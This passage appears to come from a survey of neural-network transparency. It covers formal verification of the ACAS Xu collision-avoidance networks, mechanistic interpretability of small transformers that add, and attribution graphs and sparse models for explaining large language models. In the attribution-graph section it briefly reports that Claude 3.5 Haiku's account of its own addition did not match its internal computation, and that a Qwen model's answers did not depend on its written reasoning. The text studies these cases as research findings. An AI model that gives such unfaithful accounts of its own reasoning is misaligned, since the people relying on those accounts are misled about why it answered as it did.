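| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours | Proved |

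Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two properties that failed. They accepted the violation of property 2, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and they planned to retrain the network. A failed proof can therefore mean that the network is wrong or that the property is too strict.

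In 2026, three programs settled all the ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 in under three seconds per network, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two and a half hours on average. The fastest program took 0.37 seconds to find an input that violates property 7.

### Bounds instead of cases

Most of the leading programs now start by calculating bounds. In the toy network, R outputs at most 1.5 and L at most 1, so the score is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. This doesn't prove the property, which needs a score above 1. The bound is loose because R reaches its maximum at x = 1.5 and L at x = −1, and x can't be both.

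Bounds that depend on x avoid this. Between −1 and 1.5, straight lines limit both units:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.6x + 0.6
ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.6 − 0.4x.

The units' combined output is at most 1.2 + 0.2x, which never exceeds 1.5. The score is therefore at least 1.5, which proves the property without any splitting. In a deep network, a program passes such bounds from layer to layer, handling many units at once on a graphics processor. If the final bound is too loose to prove the property, the program splits the problem and bounds each part separately. This method is branch and bound, which is also used to find optimal decision trees.

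In 2025 the contest had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A year later it had eleven teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

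The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner proved all 18 properties in that network's set, each being that small changes to certain pixels of one photo can't change its label. These properties cover a much narrower range of inputs than property 7, which covers every possible position, heading and speed. Nobody knows how to write "every photo of a dog" as a list of inequalities, so proofs about image classifiers mostly cover small changes to individual images.

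A network's size also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 questions in another set, which covered image classifiers that researchers had trained to resist small changes to an image. The set included some questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle before. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of non-linear steps. The image-classifying transformers in the contest had at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

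Other questions were whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within safe limits, and whether a larger input always gives a larger output. A lender could use the second kind of question to check that an extra unpaid bill never improves anyone's score. This check compares two runs of the same model, which the contest's new standard format for writing properties allows.

### Rounding errors

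Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1010. A network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines, and the verification program also makes rounding errors.

Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error as Reluplex ran and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that disproved a verification program's claims about a trained network. Rounding may also explain why the 2017 and 2026 results for property 2 differ by one network, although the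 two tests could have differed in other ways.

One remedy is to prove that the score clears the limit by more than the rounding error. The toy network's score is at least 1.5, and a violation would require it to fall to 1, so rounding errors smaller than 0.5 can't cause one. For a real network, someone still has to prove how large the errors can get. Jia and Rinard conclude that verification programs must account for rounding either accurately or conservatively. PyRAT's developers say their program does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

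Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs. In 2026 the organisers reran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment, though they concede that borderline cases could give different results in another environment. They have no comparable check for proofs, and usually catch a false one only if another program finds a counterexample. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions in the set of transformers that classify images, while the winning program reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the people who compiled that set had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that other software can check.

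### What a proof leaves out

Property 3 is true of all 42 networks, but it does little to ensure safety. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, so even the right advice comes too late to prevent one.

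To know whether the system prevents collisions, one has to analyse the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions, one second at a time, to see whether the system could have reached them from a safe distance. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

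This is a failure of the prototype and of the properties people had chosen to check, but mathematical analysis exposed it. Bak and Tran also proved a version of the system safe under stricter limits on the drone's speed. That version rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they enter the network, so a computer can run the network on every relevant case.

A harder objection is that an operator who asks why the drone turned left can't learn the reason from a proof that it would never have flown straight on. The network's piecewise-linear structure partly answers this objection. For any one encounter, an engineer can record which ReLUs were on and write each score as a constant plus a weighted sum of the five inputs. Unlike many post-hoc explanations, this formula is exact, but it may stop applying a moment later, when the aircraft have moved and a different set of ReLUs is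 on. In the toy network, for example, moving the intruder further right lowers the "clear of conflict" score if the intruder is already on the right and raises it if the intruder is on the left.

Verification can also show how far the inputs would have to change to alter the advisory. Katz and colleagues proved for one encounter that changing every input by up to 0.025 would never alter it, while a change of 0.05 could. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation for credit decisions. A lender with a network small enough to verify could tell a refused applicant that no income up to a certain figure would have reversed the decision, which the lender could not establish just by trying examples.

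Neither answer reveals what the hidden units have learned to detect. A verification program doesn't need this information, and its proofs are valid whether or not anyone has it.

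## A small transformer that adds: reading a formula out of the weights

Some researchers reverse engineer trained networks to find out what their hidden units compute, an approach they also call mechanistic interpretability. One of their best-studied cases is a small network that learned to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, read a trigonometric formula out of its weights.

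The network does modular addition, which is addition on a circle of numbers. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network adds modulo 113, so its inputs run from 0 to 112, and it has to subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, which makes 37 the right answer for 100 + 50.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon fitted the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs for about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the test pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

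The network is a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each input. A step called attention then mixes the two lists in proportions that can depend on the inputs. The result goes through 512 ReLU units, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

### Addition as rotation

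The days of the week make a smaller example. If we number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and space them evenly around a circle, each step is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Five days after Friday is 4 + 5 = 9, which is the same point on the circle as 9 − 7 = 2, or Wednesday.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network stores each number's position on such a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. If w is 51.4°, the inputs 4 and 5 become

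cos(4w) = −0.901, sin(4w) = −0.434
cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975.

Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(9w) = cos(4w)cos(5w) − sin(4w)sin(5w) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
sin(9w) = sin(4w)cos(5w) + cos(4w)sin(5w) = 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975.

A third identity compares this position with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

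The cosine is 1 when a + b and c are at the same place on the circle and smaller everywhere else, so the right day gets the highest score.

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store in its output weights. Multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs is harder, and the attention step and the ReLU units do it approximately.

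With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and the answers next to the right one would score 0.998. The network gets a bigger margin by using five circles at once. On each circle, adding 1 means a turn of k × 360°/113, where k is the circle's frequency. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the full formula is

score of c = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = k × 360°/113

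and each αₖ is a weight. All five cosines are 1 for the right answer. A wrong answer may be close to it on one circle but not on all of them. If every αₖ were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score about 2.6.

### How much of the network the formula accounts for

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary embedding would need waves at all 56 possible frequencies. The trained embedding had waves of noticeable size at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

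The formula also fits those later parts. Waves at the five frequencies reproduce the table of weights that turns the hidden units' outputs into scores, with an error below 0.55% of the table's size. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in output. The scoring formula explains 95% of the variation in the scores.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, because a good fit alone doesn't show that the network depends on these waves. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

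| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the hidden units pass on | 5.27 |

The last row is strong evidence that the network needs these frequencies. The two rows above it show that the formula is an imperfect description of this network, because the formula adds better than the network does. The network also computes the other 5% of the variation in the scores, which the formula leaves out and which makes the results slightly worse. SCHUFA's points table leaves nothing out, because the points make up the whole score.

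*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a network that processes its inputs one at a time. Changing the network's weights confirmed that its accuracy depended on the frequencies.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that give the same answers may calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that the one with ordinary attention used the Clock, their name for the algorithm from Nanda and colleagues. In the other, attention always mixed the two inputs equally, and they found a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

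The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two inputs' positions, which lies inside the circle. Each possible answer has a pair of opposite slices, and the network works out which pair contains the midpoint. This gives

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The new factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is 0.90 for Friday plus five days. Sunday plus three days is also Wednesday, but 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so the factor falls to 0.22. Wednesday's lead over its neighbours shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08.

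When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore fit fairly well.

The Clock formula can fit a network's output better even when the network mainly uses the Pizza algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied such a network without isolating its circles, and the Clock formula fitted its scores at 98%, against 86% for the Pizza formula. The hidden units also carried weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which help where the Pizza algorithm is weak.

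Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there were two algorithms. They examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same disc of midpoints before the ReLU units in both types, and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which shares some authors with that paper, argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions.

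Some networks may not use circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. They counted an embedding as circular only if its main patterns were almost pure waves, which is a strict definition. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

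### Testing an explanation with a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stricter test than a good fit. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with less calculation than it takes to run it on every input. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a short proof shows that the explanation is simple, and a proved accuracy close to the network's real accuracy shows that the explanation is correct.

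Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. Each transformer's attention gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the transformer copies it to the output.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
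|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because a transformer this simple, if it is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, must also be correct on related inputs with four. The third proof also uses what the researchers had learned about the attention step. It is about 67 million times shorter than the first, but the accuracy it proves is far below the model's actual accuracy. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

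The explanation isn't exact, so a proof based on it has to assume that the omitted effects reduce the right answer's lead as much as possible. Suppose that lead is 5 points, and the explanation omits 100 effects of 0.1 points each, which may be positive or negative. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1 point. But unless someone can show that they cancel, the proof must allow for 10 points, which is more than the lead. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such effects cancel.

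Yip and colleagues applied the test to the hidden layer of networks that add modulo 59. Earlier work had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the ReLU units get from one to the other. The midpoint of two positions lies in the direction of half their sum, so the network still has to double the angle. The following identity does this:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

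where φ goes once around the circle. Each hidden unit has its own φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. At the right answer the area is 0.667. Twelve evenly spaced units would give 0.715, and 24 would give 0.678.

In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. To prove an upper limit on this error without trying every input, they used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which restricts how far it can stray from the top of each rectangle. The resulting limits of 48% to 70% count as informative because they are under 100%, but they are more than ten times the real errors. They also apply only to the hidden layer and don't prove that the network answers correctly.

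The explanation fit some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. They calculated limits only for those 100.

Larger models would need much more work. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that researchers have so far written these proofs by hand.

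### Why training finds waves

A network that can represent addition with waves won't necessarily learn to do so. Nanda and colleagues followed their network through training and found that it first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built up the waves, and finally lost what it had memorised. The sudden improvement on new pairs came in the last phase, when most of the new mechanism already existed. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights, drove the change because adding with waves takes smaller weights than memorising the pairs. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never learned to add new pairs.

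*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically where the waves come from in a simpler network with no attention. Each hidden unit starts as a random mixture of all frequencies. Early in training, the frequencies grow separately, and the larger ones grow faster. As a rough picture, suppose each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, and two start at 0.10 and 0.08. After 9 units of time they reach 1.00 and 0.29, and after 9.9 they reach 10 and 0.38. The frequency that comes to dominate a unit is usually one that starts out large and whose waves in the input and output weights are already nearly aligned.

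Single units are unreliable, but their errors cancel if there are enough of them. He and colleagues prove that if the units are perfectly balanced across frequencies and positions, and the network squares numbers instead of applying ReLU, the scores for addition modulo p are proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if c is the right answer) + p/4 (for each input whose double is c).

For Friday plus five days, Wednesday gets 2.5. Counting Monday as 0, Friday is 4. Doubling 4 modulo 7 gives Tuesday and doubling 5 gives Thursday, so those two days get 0.75 each, and every other day gets −1. The formula completely describes the network's output, including which wrong answers score highest.

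The theory of training from He and colleagues assumes small starting weights and the complete addition table, while the network from Nanda and colleagues used attention and was trained on only 30% of the table. The theory therefore doesn't give that network the kind of training guarantee Lipton wanted. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that when a network has a single hidden unit, that unit may stop responding altogether or memorise one entry of the addition table instead of learning a wave.

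*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes an earlier theoretical analysis for assuming that waves are the right way to describe the weights. It tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data instead.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Another approach is to start with an algorithm that people already understand. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* for a network that classifies pictures of textures. They chose its starting weights so that it exactly computed the scattering transform, which measures how strongly patterns of different sizes and directions appear in an image. They then trained the network on real images while controlling how far its weights moved.

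Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from designing a network's layers to resemble the steps of an algorithm and then training it freely. A description of that design applies whatever the weights turn out to be, so it doesn't show what a particular network has learned. They also prove a limit on the difference between the network's error on its training images and its error on new ones. The main part of this limit doubles if the weights are allowed to move twice as far, and halves if there are four times as many training images.

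They claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" the original interpretation. Weights that stay close to their starting values can still change meaning. If training lowers an input's weight from 0.01 to -0.01, the input counts against a result it used to support.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) makes the layers themselves easier to analyse by replacing ReLU with multiplication. A network with three hidden layers is then a polynomial of degree at most 8, which standard linear algebra can break into parts. On photos of house numbers, the network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network. The researchers could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and some of the remaining parts looked like edges or rough digits. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

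### Who can follow the formula

Anyone who has the addition network's weights can quickly run it on all 12,769 pairs of numbers with a computer. This proves exactly which sums the network gets right, without using the cosine formula found in its weights. An explanation would be more useful for a network with too many possible inputs to test, but proofs based on explanations are still weak even for tiny networks.

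Anyone who can read a clock can picture the basic idea, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as turning the inputs into rotations and combining them. Checking that a particular network works this way is much harder, and takes Fourier analysis, experiments on the weights and, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, a lot of manual work. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock picture is wrong even for the networks that inspired it. A lay reader would have had no way to notice the error, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right sums.

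A user can check any sum by adding the numbers again, but the formula could show which sums to check. For example, when Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, as the formula predicts.

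## Large language models: explaining a single output

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find a formula in a network with 227,000 parameters, and large language models have billions. In one sense, though, nobody has to search for a formula, because anyone who has a model's weights can write down the complete calculation behind each of its outputs.

That calculation is the forward pass. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons processes each token separately. At the end, every token in the model's vocabulary gets a score s, which the model converts into a probability:

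probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the temperature. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, doing about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With 70 billion parameters, it does about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need over 4,400 years for one token. The prompt's tokens go through the same layers, so working out the first token of a reply to a 100-token question would take more than 400,000 years.

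A language model with published weights therefore passes the test of open calculation, but it could hardly be further from simulatable.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At temperatures above zero, the model draws each token at random, so repeating the calculation also requires the random numbers. At temperature zero, the same prompt should always give the same answer, but often it doesn't. *The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers.

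Rounding errors, which also complicated the proofs about collision-avoidance networks, make this possible. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the scores of two tokens are

"yes": 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04
"no": 10.0 + 0.06 − 0.02.

If the computer adds from left to right, "yes" gets 10.0 and "no" gets 10.1. If it combines the small numbers first, "yes" gets 10.1 and "no" gets 10.0. Real computers keep more digits, so only near-ties flip. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a single flip can change the whole answer, because everything the model writes afterwards is based on a different word.

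The order of addition varies between runs because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers up differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Rounding doesn't explain this variation in order. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same large matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result a thousand times in a row. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the forward pass can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

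Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used serving system adopted the idea. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem as affecting systems in use.

This affects the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, which tells people how different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications and reruns one with a higher income. If the answer changes, the income may be the reason, or the second request may have been processed in a different batch. To tell which, the lender would have to keep the order of the additions the same in both runs or repeat both runs many times.

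### Whether a calculation nobody can survey is an explanation

Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* calls the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of epistemic opacity the most frequently cited. Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. A forward pass of 140 billion steps seems essentially opaque to every human.

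Humphreys had suggested that such a process would become transparent if we could slow it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is not the obstacle. Even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, but we can read the record afterwards. Reading the record of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

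The model's output would be hard to explain even if people could do all the arithmetic themselves. If all eight billion people on Earth divided up the operations for one token, each would have about 18 calculations to do. They could finish in a minute, but they still wouldn't know why the model produced that token.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A full record of a forward pass, with the batch and the order of the additions, gives run transparency. An engineer needs this record to find out why two identical prompts got different answers. But the record doesn't show the algorithm that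 training produced, and Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency even if we can trace every neuron.

According to Greif, the individual steps reveal so little because computers use the same few operations to model anything. A multiplication in a language model looks the same as one in a weather forecast, and no single step represents anything about the loan or question described in the prompt. Scientists, by contrast, deliberately leave things out of their models to keep the complexity at a level people can handle.

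On this view, explaining a calculation requires compressing it. The courier's computer may carry out hundreds of machine instructions to estimate a delivery time, but the rule "four minutes per kilometre" predicts every estimate without describing any of those instructions. An explanation of a language model's output would have to compress the model's calculation similarly, and researchers can measure how much of the calculation the explanation loses.

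### A readable substitute for the model

Individual neurons are a poor starting point for compression because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and each concept is a direction in the plane:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

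A concept's reading is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by the matching component of the concept's direction. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for the other two are −0.5, so a threshold at zero picks out A. This method works as long as few concepts are present at once. The first neuron's value means little by itself because that neuron responds to all three concepts.

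Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the neurons. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a substitute whose units, called features, are far more numerous than the neurons but mostly inactive. Training minimised

error in reproducing the neurons' output + λ × a penalty for active features,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. They then labelled features by looking at texts that activate them. A feature might respond to the word "digital", for example, or push the model towards naming a sport.

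The largest substitute built for a small, 18-layer language model had 10 million features. When the researchers ran it in place of the neurons, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure covers the less obvious cases. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. Its average error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's substitute.

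To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the substitute gets wrong on that prompt as extra "error nodes", and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The result matches the original's output exactly, but only in the way that a household budget always balances if it has a line for "other". The contribution of one feature to another is then

activity of the first feature × weight of the connection,

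and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming contributions. Researchers can draw these as a network of arrows from the prompt to the output, which they call an attribution graph.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the less influential parts. For one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym, they reported how much of the explanation remained after these deletions. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph explains, counting deleted nodes as unexplained.

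| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person might be able to study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but by then over 40% of what matters is missing.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the new answer came from the original model and not the substitute model.

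Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures involve outputs that a user would especially want explained. In one case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled words, for a program to search for passwords. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. In another case, the model correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that the model had marked option B as correct, but not how it had identified the right answer, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

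The substitute may also get the right result in a different way from the original. When the researchers changed features in both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

### What the model wrote about its own addition

Attribution graphs also let researchers compare a model's internal computation with the model's own explanation of it. For the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes running in parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimated the total at about 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

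They then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the researchers had found that the model used the two parallel routes instead. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The interventions mostly support the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91.

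The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in some contexts that didn't look like addition. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Arithmetic features are unusually easy to interpret, because researchers can check them on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled several when they looked only at example texts. For example, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals.

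The school method is a false description of what the model did, but it is a valid reason to believe that the answer is 95, and the user can check it. A written reason for refusing a loan may neither describe what the model did nor justify the refusal. If a model writes that an applicant's income was too low, she can confirm her income, but she can't tell whether it affected the output. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested whether a Qwen model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote out with them. On a scale from 0, where the answer depends only on what the written reasoning encodes, to 1, where it depends entirely on something else, the model consistently scored above 0.8.

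### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can train a new model that is easier to interpret, instead of building a substitute for an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

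The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could perform it with every other neuron fixed at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

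One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it sets the closing mark.

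Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts a double closing bracket. If the list reaches 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly predict a single closing bracket.

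Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An explanation that predicts new errors is more useful than one that only fits known outputs. A user with this explanation would know to check long nested lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues write that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits the team studied in detail, and the team had picked those circuits because they looked simple.

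They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to close with the other mark. These results are preliminary, but if the method works for larger models, developers could keep their efficient model and use the sparse one to study a narrow set of behaviours.

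*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that researchers can state and test, which is not true of ordinary models. This property is close to Lipton's decomposability.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A sizeable network has too many subsets of neurons to test them all for the smallest circuit that produces an output. Deleting neurons one at a time is much faster but can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose an output needs either neuron A alone or neurons B and C together. If a program deletes A first, it must keep both B and C, and it ends with a circuit twice as large as necessary.

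Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method could do better. They proved that many questions about circuits in standard layered networks are intractable, even to answer approximately. They also found that some less demanding questions are tractable.

These proofs rely on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. They also concern the worst case, as does the proof that verifying a network is NP-complete. Despite that proof, programs settled every question about the collision-avoidance networks. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, especially if researchers train them to have small circuits, as Gao and colleagues did.

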